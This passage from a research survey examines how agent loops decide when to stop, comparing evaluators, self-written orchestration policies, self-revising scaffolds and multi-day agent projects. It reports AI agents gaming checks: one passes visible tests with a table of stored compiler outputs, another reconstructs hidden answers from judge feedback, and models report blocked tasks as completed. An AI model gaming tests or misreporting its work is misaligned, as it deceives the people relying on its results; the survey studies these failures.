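GPT-5.4 gained 5.7 points from goal mode, but most of this came from the web backend and symbolic integration tasks. The average gain on the other 12 tasks was 1.2 points. Some of GPT-5.4's results come from one or two runs instead of three because of unstable connections. Replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 in the standard scaffold added 16.5 points, far more than any change in how the run continued.

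The standard scaffold already prevents the model from choosing to stop, so this experiment mostly compares ways of organizing a run that continues anyway. Measuring the value of continuing would require a setting where the model could stop whenever it judged the work finished.

### Asking the agent to stop sooner

*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) varied only the instruction about continuing. The baseline was "Continue working until you have completed your task." The alternative, Stop-and-report, told the agent to continue while it was confident, and to stop and report any problem or ambiguity before doing anything else.

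Nobody read the reports. If the agent stopped early, a short script resumed the same conversation, reminded the agent of its goal and suggested rereading the task description if necessary. The script did this for both versions, so the new wording affected when the agent handed back control, but the run still continued.

The experiments, which ended in October 2026, covered the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, 106 text-based mazes and 89 command-line tasks. The game and maze scores reward both solving a level and using few actions. Each cell gives the baseline score followed by the score with Stop-and-report:

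| Model and reasoning effort | ARC-AGI-3 | AGI Maze | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 → 34.9 | 50.9 → 51.6 | 79.4 → 80.3 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5 → 52.4 | 63.3 → 66.7 | 82.8 → 83.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8 → 77.3 | 60.4 → 63.3 | 84.3 → 86.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6 → 91.0 | 69.4 → 71.9 | 86.9 → 85.4 |

The instruction to stop sooner raised the average score in every game and maze comparison here, but made little difference on the command-line tasks. Rodionov developed the wording on the ARC games, so the maze results are the fairer test. They are averages of three runs, and most of the gains are small.

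Stop-and-report improved results but cost between 2% and 52% more on the ARC games, by a measure based on token prices. Rodionov suggests that a pause may help the agent reconsider a bad approach, or may simply lead it to reason more where it is unsure. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. Rodionov also cites s1, an experiment in which Muennighoff and colleagues intervened in a similar way inside a single call, prolonging a model's reasoning when it tried to finish. Some of the benefit of making a model continue may therefore not require an outer loop.

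Rodionov also moved a related decision from the model to the script. The description of the ARC games tells the agent to restart a level after losing. When the script did the restarting instead, scores rose by a further 2 to 11 points, and the cost for GPT-5.5 at high effort tripled. Evidently a model can be told when to try again and still not do it reliably, and a few lines of code can do it instead.

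### Fifty loops and their named endings

A bare decision to stop doesn't reveal why the run ended. In July 2026, Macedo classified the 50 entries in the Loop Library, a public catalogue of instructions that people hand to coding agents. In 74% of them, the instructions named the possible endings. Macedo distinguishes five:

- success, when a check confirms the goal
- nothing to do, when the agent finds no work
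- blocked, when the agent needs something it cannot get, such as a permission
- stalled, when several rounds bring no progress
- exhausted, when the budget runs out

The right response depends on why the run ended. If an agent is blocked by a missing permission, a person can grant it, but more budget will not help. If a run used up its budget while still improving, it may be worth giving it more time, but if it had stalled, it probably needs a new approach. Macedo insists that a run that ends in an error or runs out of budget must never count as a success.

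For example, a loop that adds tests to a codebase might end in success when a coverage tool reports that the tests run every line, in a stall after two rounds without improvement, or in an exhausted budget after a fixed number of turns. In each round, the agent writes one test and proves that the test can catch a bug by showing that it fails on broken code and passes on correct code.

Macedo also grouped the loops by their main type of check. Half used a deterministic check, such as a test that passes or fails, another 20% used a fixed rule, such as a required format, and 22% used a model as the judge. People started 78% of the loops by hand, so a person had usually decided that there was work to do.

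Macedo ran none of the loops, so these figures describe what people wrote, not how the loops performed. Macedo was also the only person to classify them. A named ending is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. When Wang and colleagues removed a tool in one experiment, most of the models' reports described a blocked task as completed.

One remedy is to let the model propose an ending and have something else approve it. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) describes a design in which the agent submits a certificate listing its evidence. An ordinary program checks the certificate against the task's requirements and a log that nobody can alter before letting the run end.

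### Anthropic's separate evaluator

Some work has no pass-or-fail test. In March 2026, Anthropic published an engineer's account of building websites and applications with one agent that did the work and another that judged it. The engineer had found that agents confidently praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. A separate evaluator was lenient too, but making it sceptical was easier than making an agent critical of its own work.

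For website design, the engineer wrote four criteria: overall quality, originality, craft and functionality. The evaluator opened each page in a browser, used it, scored it and wrote a critique for the next round. Runs took 5 to 15 rounds and up to four hours.

It is hard to choose when to stop, as the results show. By round nine, a site for a fictional Dutch art museum was polished but predictable. In round ten the agent scrapped it and built a three-dimensional gallery with doorways between the rooms, which the engineer thought was far more creative. In other runs, though, the engineer preferred a middle version to the last one.

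For whole applications, a planning agent first expanded a short request into a specification. Before each stage of work, the builder and the evaluator negotiated a written definition of "done". The definition for one stage of a program for making video games had 27 criteria. The evaluator then clicked through the running program and sent the work back if it scored below the threshold on any criterion.

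A single agent given the same request produced a game maker whose characters did not respond to the controls. The full system's version was playable but cost more than 20 times as much. With only one run of each and such a large difference in spending, the comparison can't show how much the evaluator contributed.

The evaluator also needed a person's judgement. In early runs it found real faults, dismissed them as minor and approved the work. The engineer repeatedly read its logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its prompt to correct them. The standard for stopping therefore came largely from the engineer.

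Better models made parts of the system unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up early when it judged that its context window was nearly full, so the original design regularly started a fresh session. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, and the engineer removed the restarts. With Opus 4.6, the engineer also stopped dividing the work into stages and moved the evaluator to the end of the build. The new system built a music program in about four hours for \$124, and the builder worked coherently for more than two of those hours.

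The evaluator had become an unnecessary expense on easier work, but it remained useful near the limit of what the model could do. In the music program, it found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound. The reduced need for the evaluator on easier work supports the view that the model holds much of the ability, since good judgement about when to stop had partly moved from the scaffold into the model.

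### When a loop satisfies the wrong test

An outside test gives firmer evidence than a model's opinion, but a loop will optimize for whatever the test measures. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see one set of tests, which checked each required feature separately. A hidden set checked whether the same features worked together, which the written specification also required.

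If $s_{\text{visible}}$ and $s_{\text{hidden}}$ are the shares of tests passed, the gap is

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

A large gap means that a loop relying on the visible tests would stop too early.

In one task, an agent running in Codex had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" recognised each test program and returned the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

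Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The outer loop kept several versions and selected the one with the highest score on the visible tests, which was the table. Here the extra rounds made the final product worse, although every part of the loop worked as designed.

Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping results could not find columns that came from joining two tables. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test results "reward hacking". That term is too strong for such cases, since an honest programmer can also fail at the harder combinations. But the effect on the stopping decision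 is the same, because the work looks finished when the visible tests pass.

Running more rounds did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it. Changing the loop did not reliably close it either. With Claude Code, the gap was between 43 and 48 points under all three search methods, including Ralph-style sequential refinement. Stronger models had smaller gaps on average. Adding combined tests to the visible set cut the database's gap from 35 points to 9 but widened the compiler's by 25.

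Detailed feedback can also reveal the answers. While developing *EdgeBench*, ByteDance's researchers set a task to predict fluid flow past a cylinder. The judge returned the size of the error for each case. Suppose a hidden answer is 3. A guess of 0 gives an error of 3, so the answer must be 3 or −3. A guess of 1 gives an error of 2, which leaves only 3. An agent reconstructed the hidden answers this way over more than 400 submissions. Its table of answers scored a perfect 1.000, while the best submission that modelled the physics scored 0.165.

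The researchers revised or dropped such tasks before the final benchmark. The case is still a clear example of a loop achieving something a single call could not, because the information needed to get around the task came from repeated submissions.

These failures support part of the objection that a loop only moves the unspecified part elsewhere. A test suite is a specification that someone wrote. The table of stored outputs met nearly all of that specification but not the intention behind it, which existed only in the written description and in the minds of the people who wanted a compiler. When a scaffold uses a test suite to decide when to stop, the people who wrote the suite made much of that decision before the run began.

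The objection is weaker where the test captures nearly everything that matters. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so a loop that stops when the checker accepts a proof can be wrong only if someone stated the theorem badly. Whoever stated the theorem has still done some of the work, but stating a theorem is usually much easier than proving it. Writing a complete test for a compiler or a website may be nearly as hard as building it, so a person who supplies one has supplied a large part of the solution.

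## Whether a model can write its own loop

In most scaffolds, programmers write the orchestration policy, so a sceptic can credit them with part of whatever the agent achieves. The most direct test of this objection is to let the model write the policy. In *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, O'Connor (2026) built a system with no fixed agent loop. The system runs each of the model's outputs as a program, which determines whether to call the model again and what the next call receives.

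### When an orchestration policy is fixed

O'Connor describes an agent as an agentic machine $(S, p, h)$. $S$ is the set of states the system can be in, and the prompt function $p$ gives the text that the model receives in each state. The harness function $h$ takes a state and one of the model's possible outputs, $C$, and gives the next state:

$$h: S \times C \to S \cup \{\mathbf{1}, \uparrow\}$$

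The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ means that the run halts, and $\uparrow$ means that the scaffold's code runs forever without calling the model again.

In a plain tool loop, the state is the transcript. The function $p$ returns the whole transcript, and $h$ runs the requested tool and appends the result. The model chooses the tool, but nothing it writes can delete a line, so it can never reach a state with a shorter transcript. O'Connor calls an orchestration policy fixed when, as here, the model can't reach some states whatever it writes.

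A toy machine has two states, 0 and 1. The model sees the current state and answers 0 or 1. If the next state is the sum of the current state and the answer, with 1 + 1 counting as 0, the model can reach either state from either one. If the next state is their product, the model can choose either state from state 1 but can never leave state 0. If the next state always equals the current one, the model's answer has no effect.

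A state allows self-programmed execution if the model can move the machine from it to any state, or to an equivalent copy of that state, by producing the right output. A copy is equivalent if it gives the model the same prompt and responds in the same way to every later output.

### Running the output as a program

The simplest way to create such a state is to send the model a prompt $q$ and run whatever comes back:

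$$x^* := \text{let } c = \operatorname{lm}\, q \text{ in } \operatorname{eval}\, c$$

Here $\operatorname{lm}$ calls the model and $\operatorname{eval}$ runs its output as a program. O'Connor proves in Theorem 2.5 that the model can reach every state of the machine from $x^*$. Each state is a program that has run as far as its next model call, so the model can reach it by outputting the program's source code, which $\operatorname{eval}$ then runs up to that call.

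A corollary extends this to other scaffolds. Any computable scaffold amounts to a program that repeatedly computes a prompt, calls the model and computes the next state. The model can write that program in its first output, so it can install a plain tool loop, a session loop or any other scaffold that uses the same kinds of prompts and outputs. It can even install a loop that its later outputs cannot change.

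The theorem concerns which programs a model could write, not whether it writes useful ones, and it holds even for a model that outputs random code. O'Connor also notes that people could write any such program in advance. Self-programmed execution therefore adds no new computations, but it changes who specifies the policy, which is what the objection is about.

This example, simplified from O'Connor's, takes one step of a tool loop:

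```
text = read_file("README.md")
next_prompt = this_program() + "text = " + quote(text)
run(complete(next_prompt))
```

The model writes all three lines. The first reads a file, and the second builds a prompt from the program's own source code and the file's contents. The third has the model continue that prompt, then runs the prompt and the continuation together as a new program. The model would leave the file out of the second line to forget it, and would leave out the third line to stop.

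This would not work in an ordinary programming language. The new program begins with the text of the old one, so running it would read the file and call the model again, endlessly. O'Connor created SPELL, a dialect of the programming language Lisp in which only a program's last expression can use tools or call the model. Once the model adds another expression, the earlier one stays in the text as a record but can no longer do either. Each new program also starts with fresh variables, so it cannot overwrite values in the program that called it.

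### Recursive language models

A recursive language model offers part of this freedom. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store a long prompt as a variable in a Python session and tell the model only basic facts about it, such as its length and opening words. The model writes code that can search the text, cut it into pieces and call a language model on each piece. The harness runs the code, shows the model a shortened version of any printed output, and calls the model again. The loop ends when the code sets a variable named `Final`.

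The model writes its policy for delegating work in code, but the harness still keeps the history and starts each of the main agent's turns. In a plain tool loop, the harness controls all three. Delegating from code is useful because a few lines can make thousands of calls, whereas an ordinary agent has to write out each request to a helper.

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab tested GPT-5, which has a context window of 272,000 tokens, and used the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls made from code. One task was to answer questions by combining facts from several of 1,000 documents. OOLONG asks questions that depend on nearly every line of a text, and OOLONG-Pairs asks for lists that depend on nearly every pair of entries. The scores are out of 100:

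| Method | 1,000 documents (6–11 million tokens) | OOLONG (131,000 tokens) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0.0 (too long) | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, with the text in a file | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive model, no calls from code | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive model, one level of calls | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive model, up to three levels | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

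On the document questions, nearly all the gain came from keeping the text outside the context window. Letting code call the model added about three points, and an ordinary coding agent did slightly better. Recursion mattered much more on OOLONG-Pairs. That input fits easily into GPT-5's window, so length alone cannot explain the near-zero score from a single call. The answers are long lists, which a single call has to write out in full, while code can assemble them from many small results.

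Some models do worse with this freedom. Allowing Qwen3-Coder-480B two levels of calls instead of one lowered its OOLONG score from 48 to 26. The model often made syntax errors, and the extra level gave it more chances to make them.

Advice from people also made a large difference. On LongCoT-mini, a set of long problems with interdependent parts, GPT-5.2 scored 38.7% alone and 50.6% as a recursive model. When Zhang, Kraska and Khattab added hints on how to divide the problems, the recursive model scored 65.6%. On the mathematics problems, recursion alone lowered the score from 26.0% to 5.6%, but recursion with the hints raised it to 32.0%. Overall, the hints added more than the recursion did, which is consistent with the objection.

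Training can provide some of this skill instead. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,000 recorded runs in which a larger model worked recursively on unrelated tasks. The fine-tuned model's scores rose by a median of 28%.

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) defines a simpler design, in which the model opens and closes subproblems with reserved markers in its own output. The model works on each subproblem in a separate context and returns only the answer. If it never returns an answer to the main problem, its output is mathematically undefined. The experiments avoided this with a limit on iterations. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes the contexts as a stack and the model sees only the top one. The model chooses the subproblems, but a fixed rule determines what it sees in each call.

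### What models write when they control the policy

No model had any training in SPELL, so each had to learn the language from its system prompt. O'Connor tested six models on samples of 32 tasks from two coding benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Lite. One SWE-bench task failed to start for every model, which left 31:

| Model | Terminal-Bench solved (of 32) | Ended in error | SWE-bench Lite solved (of 31) | Ended in error |
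|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17 | 5 | 17 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17 | 6 | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 7 | 16 | 6 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 13 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 12 | 10 | 12 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 11 |

All six could therefore act as agents without a fixed loop, though some did so unreliably. To find out whether writing the policy helped, O'Connor ran GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning effort in SPELL and in two ordinary scaffolds on the full benchmarks:

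| Tasks solved and total cost | SPELL | Codex | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (80 tasks) | 36, \$26 | 39, \$47 | 44, \$31 |
| SWE-bench Lite (300 tasks) | 171, \$102 | 172, \$162 | 168, \$87 |

SPELL used about a quarter as many tokens as Codex overall. At this effort level, it used about a seventh as many on Terminal-Bench and a third as many on SWE-bench Lite. At least part of the saving came from a function that shows the model a tool's result for one turn and then deletes it. The saving in money was smaller because the SPELL agents wrote about three times as much text, and output tokens cost far more than repeated input.

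The comparison with mini-SWE-agent is less favourable to SPELL. On Terminal-Bench, mini-SWE-agent's simple fixed loop solved nine tasks that SPELL did not, while SPELL solved only one that mini-SWE-agent did not. On SWE-bench Lite, the difference between the two was not statistically significant. SPELL also did worse than Codex at answering questions about long documents (61.0% against 67.5%). On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, it scored 42.1% against 63.2% and cost three times as much. GPT-5.4 had probably been trained in something like Codex but had not been trained with SPELL, so these results may underestimate what a model trained to use SPELL could do. They still give no evidence that writing its own policy currently makes a model more capable.

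The policies were mostly conventional. In 1,125 recorded runs, GPT-5.4 never used SPELL's basic self-call directly and instead used ready-made functions that together recreate a tool loop. It often deleted old results and usually ran several tools per turn. It tried to contact a helper agent only once, and that helper did not exist. O'Connor then added instructions urging the model to divide its work among helpers, but it created none in the 29 completed runs.

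To see whether GPT-5.4 could write more elaborate policies, O'Connor set it three games, with eight trials each:

- In an auction, the program collects sealed bids from three separate calls and picks the highest. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 8 of 8 trials.
- In a game of telephone, a program loop passes a sentence through eight calls, and each call rewords it. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 4 of 8.
- In a guessing game, the program keeps an animal secret while fresh calls see only the public questions and answers. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 7 of 8.

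The model could evidently write such programs when asked, so its plain policies on ordinary tasks were partly habit. But the instructions for these games described the structure in detail. The telephone prompt, for example, specified a loop over relay numbers 1 through 8. O'Connor supplied much of the policy in English, and the model translated it into code.

In a harder version, the model had to start agents that ran at the same time and exchanged messages. GPT-5.4 managed this in 9 of 24 trials and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol in 22 of 24, although in 13 of those 22 the agents made mistakes they recovered from or broke the game's rules. The difference is probably real, but its size is somewhat uncertain because GPT-5.6 Sol scored all the trials, including its own. A 15-minute limit also cut off eight of GPT-5.4's trials but did not work during the first 12 of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

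A better model therefore needed less help to run the same kind of policy, which fits the view that the ability is in the trained model. O'Connor suggests training a model to use SPELL and leaves open whether it would find better strategies than the ones people have designed.

### Scaffolds that revise themselves

Other systems revise the scaffold between tasks instead of writing a policy during each one. They build on Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving the change is beneficial. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses benchmark scores instead.

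Their system began with a simple coding agent that could run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, a fixed program picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent read the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. The program then tested the new version and archived it if it could still edit code.

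The best agent solved 50% of tasks in samples of up to 200 from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20% for the original. This was about as good as the best human-designed open-source agent that the benchmark's maintainers had checked. The improvements included editing specific lines instead of whole files, and having a model choose the best of several attempts.

The search used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these changes also helped other models. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both scaffolds, it scored 19.0% in the original and 59.5% in the revised one. This is good evidence that a model can do some of the design work that the objection attributes to people.

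Part of the measured gain, however, comes from selection, because picking the best of many agents on a small sample favours those that were lucky on it. On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, the best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7% on the full set. The original agent scored about 14% on both.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran the search with the original agent making every revision. The gains in that run tapered off quickly, so improvements to the agent seem to have made it better at improving itself further. Results were also worse when they dropped the archive and always revised the latest version.

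The system could not change its model, its benchmark, its archive or the rule for choosing agents. *Hyperagents* (2026) also makes the procedure that generates revisions editable, but keeps the archive-based search. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its descendants perform instead of by its own score, so it too needs a way to measure performance. The closest system to O'Connor's in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, is Live-SWE-agent, which changes its scaffold, especially its tools, while working on a task.

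Self-revision does not extend what a system can compute either. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) treats the changing program as part of the system's state. If a computer can carry out every revision and test, a single unchanging program can simulate the whole process.

*OpenLoopEvolve* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets a model revise the rules of the loop more directly. The loop's policy is a document with eight parts, covering observation, planning, memory, action, verification, recovery, stopping and budget. A language model uses records of earlier runs to propose a new version. The system compares the two versions on the same tasks and adopts the new one only if it passes fixed tests of benefit, evidence quality, risk and cost. A new version takes effect only between tasks, and the system can restore the old one if results get worse.

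The test was YC-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated business for a year. Each policy had three runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| Policy | Average final funds | Runs that lasted the year |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own loop | \$518,000 | 1 of 3 |
| Initial written policy, unchanged | \$366,000 | 1 of 3 |
| Policy revised during the run | \$879,000 | 2 of 3 |
| Policy revised beforehand | \$975,000 | 3 of 3 |

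The revised policies ended with 140% and 166% more funds than the initial written policy. But that policy did worse than the benchmark's own loop, and the gains over that loop were 70% and 88%. Three runs per policy are too few to establish the size of the improvement. The revised policies also used more than twice as many tokens as the benchmark's loop, including those used to test new versions. Since the revisions could change all eight parts of the policy, the experiment does not show whether better rules for stopping contributed.

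### What people still supply

Even in SPELL, the model does not make every continuation decision. If a program fails, the interpreter adds an error message and instructions for recovery, then calls the model again. This small fixed policy matters because the models made many errors. Limits on time, spending and the depth of nested calls can also end a run that the model chose to continue.

People also choose the available tools and write the first program, which contains the task and one call to the model. The tools and the program are too general to give the objection much support.

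The instructions contain more human judgement. SPELL's system prompt is about 3,000 words long, comparable to the prompts in Codex, but much of it explains the language. It also recommends patterns and describes context tokens as the model's "scarcest resource". GPT-5.4's habit of deleting old results was therefore partly O'Connor's idea. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026), the prompt for a recursive language model similarly instructs it to plan in prose and then run one block of code every turn.

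O'Connor gave GPT-5.4 about 1,000 words of further advice on how to research, plan, implement and verify a change. With the advice, the number of the 80 Terminal-Bench tasks it solved stayed at 35 at low reasoning effort, rose from 36 to 40 at medium and from 40 to 43 at high. These gains are too small to distinguish from chance. The same advice was available on request in the main experiments, but no model requested it.

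A model that writes its own loop can work on a task without a measure of success. In O'Connor's experiments, the agents never saw the tests that produced their final scores and had to judge for themselves when to stop. People still need such a measure to find out whether the model's loop is any good. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* and *OpenLoopEvolve*, by contrast, use scores to decide which revisions to keep, so they cannot improve without a measure that someone has already written.

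## What long runs have produced and what people supplied

Most of the experiments so far lasted hours and ended in a score, but a few runs have lasted days or months and produced something other people can use or check. Huntley kept a Ralph loop going for three months to build a programming language. In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic described how 16 agents had written a C compiler. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory used a system called Harness-of-Harness to build a shooting game in more than 70 rounds. In August 2026 dozens of agents at Anthropic turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check. In September about 10,000 agents at OpenAI solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

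None of these runs had a control group, so they cannot isolate the effect of the loop. But the people responsible have published their own accounts, which make it fairly clear who supplied what:

| | Huntley's language | C compiler | Shooting game | Fermat proof | Navier–Stokes proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and cost | Three months, no figure given | Two weeks, just under \$20,000 | Several days, more than 70 rounds | 11 days, 6 billion output tokens | 88 hours, millions of dollars |
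| Who set the goal | Huntley, very loosely | The researcher | People, in a product document | People, in one line of code | OpenAI staff, from a list of prize problems |
| Who split the work | The agent, from its own to-do list | The agents, until they got stuck on the Linux kernel | A planning agent, in a cycle that people designed | The agents, on a platform that people built | Staff split it between groups, and agents within them |
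| Who supplied the checks | The agent ran tests, and Huntley watched | The researcher, using existing test suites and another compiler | A testing agent, guided by the product document | A proof checker, with agents reviewing one another | A proof checker, after the search |
| Where the method came from | Standard compiler techniques | Standard techniques, with some design choices by the researcher | The agents, with tools that people chose | A published proof from the 1990s | Earlier work by two mathematicians, extended by the agents |
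| What people did during the run | Rewrote prompts and deleted bad plans | Wrote new tests and assigned roles | Restored network and API access | Suggested priorities | Moved agents, passed on results and upgraded the model |
| What ended it | Huntley, since the loop had no end | The researcher, since the loop had no end | The researchers' cutoff for analysis | The last open statement was proved | The agents found a proof |

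### A loose goal and a strict one

Huntley asked for a language like Go but with slang keywords, and let the agent choose what else to add. The resulting language, Cursed, uses `slay` to define a function and `damn` to return a value. Huntley reports in *i ran Claude in a loop for three months* that Cursed can run programs directly or compile them for Mac, Linux and Windows. It relies on LLVM, an existing toolkit, to produce the machine code.

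Much of it is unfinished, including the standard library and the text editor extensions. Even the example program in Huntley's announcement uses `struct` and `null` where the word list above it has `squad` and `nah`, and marks comments with `//` instead of `fr fr`, though the compiler may accept both. Dex records that Ralph built the language three times, first in C, then in Rust and finally in Zig, so the work did not accumulate steadily over the three months.

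Huntley had never written a compiler before, so the model must have supplied most of the specialist knowledge. But he thinks fixing the remaining problems will take more loops run by people who know compilers and can guide the work through prompts. The project's success is also hard to judge, because almost any result would satisfy an instruction to add whatever seems appropriate.

The C compiler project had a clear pass-or-fail goal. The compiler had to be able to build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and could use no code beyond Rust's standard library. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each running in a Ralph-style loop and sharing code through Git. An agent claimed a task by adding a small file to a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to choose another.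 No agent was in charge, and each usually picked whatever problem seemed most obvious.

Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and other feedback. He watched for mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. When new features began to break old ones, he added a system that checked every change against the existing tests.

His most important intervention came when the agents reached the kernel. Until then, each agent could work on a different failing test. The kernel was a single huge task, so having 16 agents no longer helped. They all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's work.

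Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler. A script compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in the files the new compiler had compiled. If it failed, the script could recompile some of those files with GCC to narrow the search. Agents could then fix different bugs in different files. The agents made the repairs, but a person found the way to divide the work, which is what we would expect if the objection is right that the loop only moves the unspecified part elsewhere.

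The finished compiler has 100,000 lines, builds Linux for three families of processor, and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. But the programs it produces are less efficient than those GCC produces with every optimization turned off. It also calls GCC to compile the 16-bit code that Linux needs to start on ordinary PCs, because its own version of that code was more than 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. Its assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a program that can run, were still unreliable, so Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration.

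Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults, but new features and repairs kept breaking features that had worked. He concluded that the project had nearly reached the model's limits. The loop could have continued indefinitely, but by then extra turns were achieving little.

Better models had made more difference. Carlini had given earlier Claude 4 models the same project. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not build any large real project. If the scaffolds were similar, this supports the view that the ability is mainly in the trained model. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) summarizes a review by the compiler expert Chris Lattner, who was generally impressed. Lattner thinks AI is automating implementation, which makes design and judgement more important.

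The agents still needed some kind of loop, because they wrote 140 million tokens, far more than any single call can hold. At about ten tokens a line, the finished compiler is about a million tokens long, so less than 1% of what they wrote ended up in it. The rest was reasoning, commands, tests and code that later versions replaced.

### Turning the manager into part of the scaffold

Harness-of-Harness gives agents some of the work that Carlini did himself. Yan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-of-Harness*, divide each round between three separate sessions of the same model:

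1. A planner reads the specification, the current project and the last test report, and chooses a small set of related changes. The plan must fix known problems and also add something new.
2. A developer makes the changes and tests them along the way. No other role may edit the project.
3. A tester examines a frozen copy and reports which requirements have evidence behind them and which do not.

After three rounds, this raised scores by an average of 52.25% over the same agents working alone, across three benchmarks and three pairings of model and coding agent. Three of the nine gains in that average are gains in win rate, the share of comparisons a system wins against the other systems in the study. Win rate measures how often a system's result is better, but not by how much. Without those three, the average gain is about 42%.

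The agents working alone also had only one pass at each task, so some of the gain came from working longer. To measure this, Yan and colleagues told an ordinary Codex session with GPT-5.5 to continue after each pass on 45 game-building tasks:

| Passes | Ordinary session, told to continue | Harness-of-Harness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.6 | 59.7 |
| 2 | 55.0 | 64.8 |
| 3 | 58.2 | 71.5 |

Continuing for two more passes added 8.7 points, and the three-role structure added another 13.3. Three rounds of Harness-of-Harness used a third more tokens than three ordinary passes. But two rounds used fewer tokens than three ordinary passes and still scored 6.6 points higher, so the extra tokens do not explain the difference.

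The score also depended on what carried over between rounds. The three-round score fell by 7.9 points when each round had to rebuild the game from an empty folder, and by 6.3 when the planner could not see evidence from earlier tests. The number of rounds was fixed in advance, so none of the gain depended on a decision about whether to continue.

For the shooting game, *Fusepoint*, GPT-5.6 Sol ran in the same three roles for several days. The product document described a five-minute mission in which the player had to capture two points in order and defuse a bomb in three stages, facing 18 enemies in groups of 3, 5 and 10. It left the order of work, the engineering and the test plan to the system. People also supplied tools for operating the game engine, finding or generating artwork, and testing.

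Once the run began, people intervened only to restore network or API access. This makes *Fusepoint* the best evidence among the five that a loop can keep a project going for days without anyone steering it. However, the game is only one short mission in a familiar genre. Yan and colleagues describe it as complete and playable, with polished graphics and sound, but they are judging their own system's work. On a benchmark with hidden tests, their strongest pairing still failed about a third of them after three rounds.

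### Fermat's Last Theorem in 29,511 pieces

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Anthropic's agents had to rewrite a version of that proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A human project at Imperial College London with the same long-term aim has funding until 2029.

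According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and no other mathematics or Lean code. They occasionally commented on priorities, as when the researcher Tianyi Peng wrote that one construction "sounds high priority". The agents followed three other mathematicians' simplified version of Wiles's argument and adapted 106 files from the Imperial project and an earlier project.

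The first attempts failed. Anthropic says the agents had some early success but soon lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded after a switch to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng's group at Columbia University had built. In its own account, the group credits the platform with making the proof possible (DAPLab, 2026).

Prove2Me keeps a graph of theorems, each linked to the ones it depends on. An agent can prove a theorem by assuming the ones it depends on are true, while other agents work on those. When every branch ends in a finished proof, the theorem at the top is proved. An agent with no memory of earlier work can also use the graph to see which statements are still unproved.

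The failed attempts lacked a good way to store and share the state of the project, since they already had capable agents working over many calls. This fits the results of controlled experiments on memory, although Anthropic may have changed other things between attempts. The 11-day figure leaves out the failed attempts, which contributed about 7% of the final proof, not counting generated boilerplate.

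The agents wrote the intermediate statements themselves and usually reviewed one another's before anyone tried to prove them. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by working out a case that the first had only argued about. Examples like this show that the agents could correct errors, but not how often they did, because Claude chose most of the excerpts Anthropic published.

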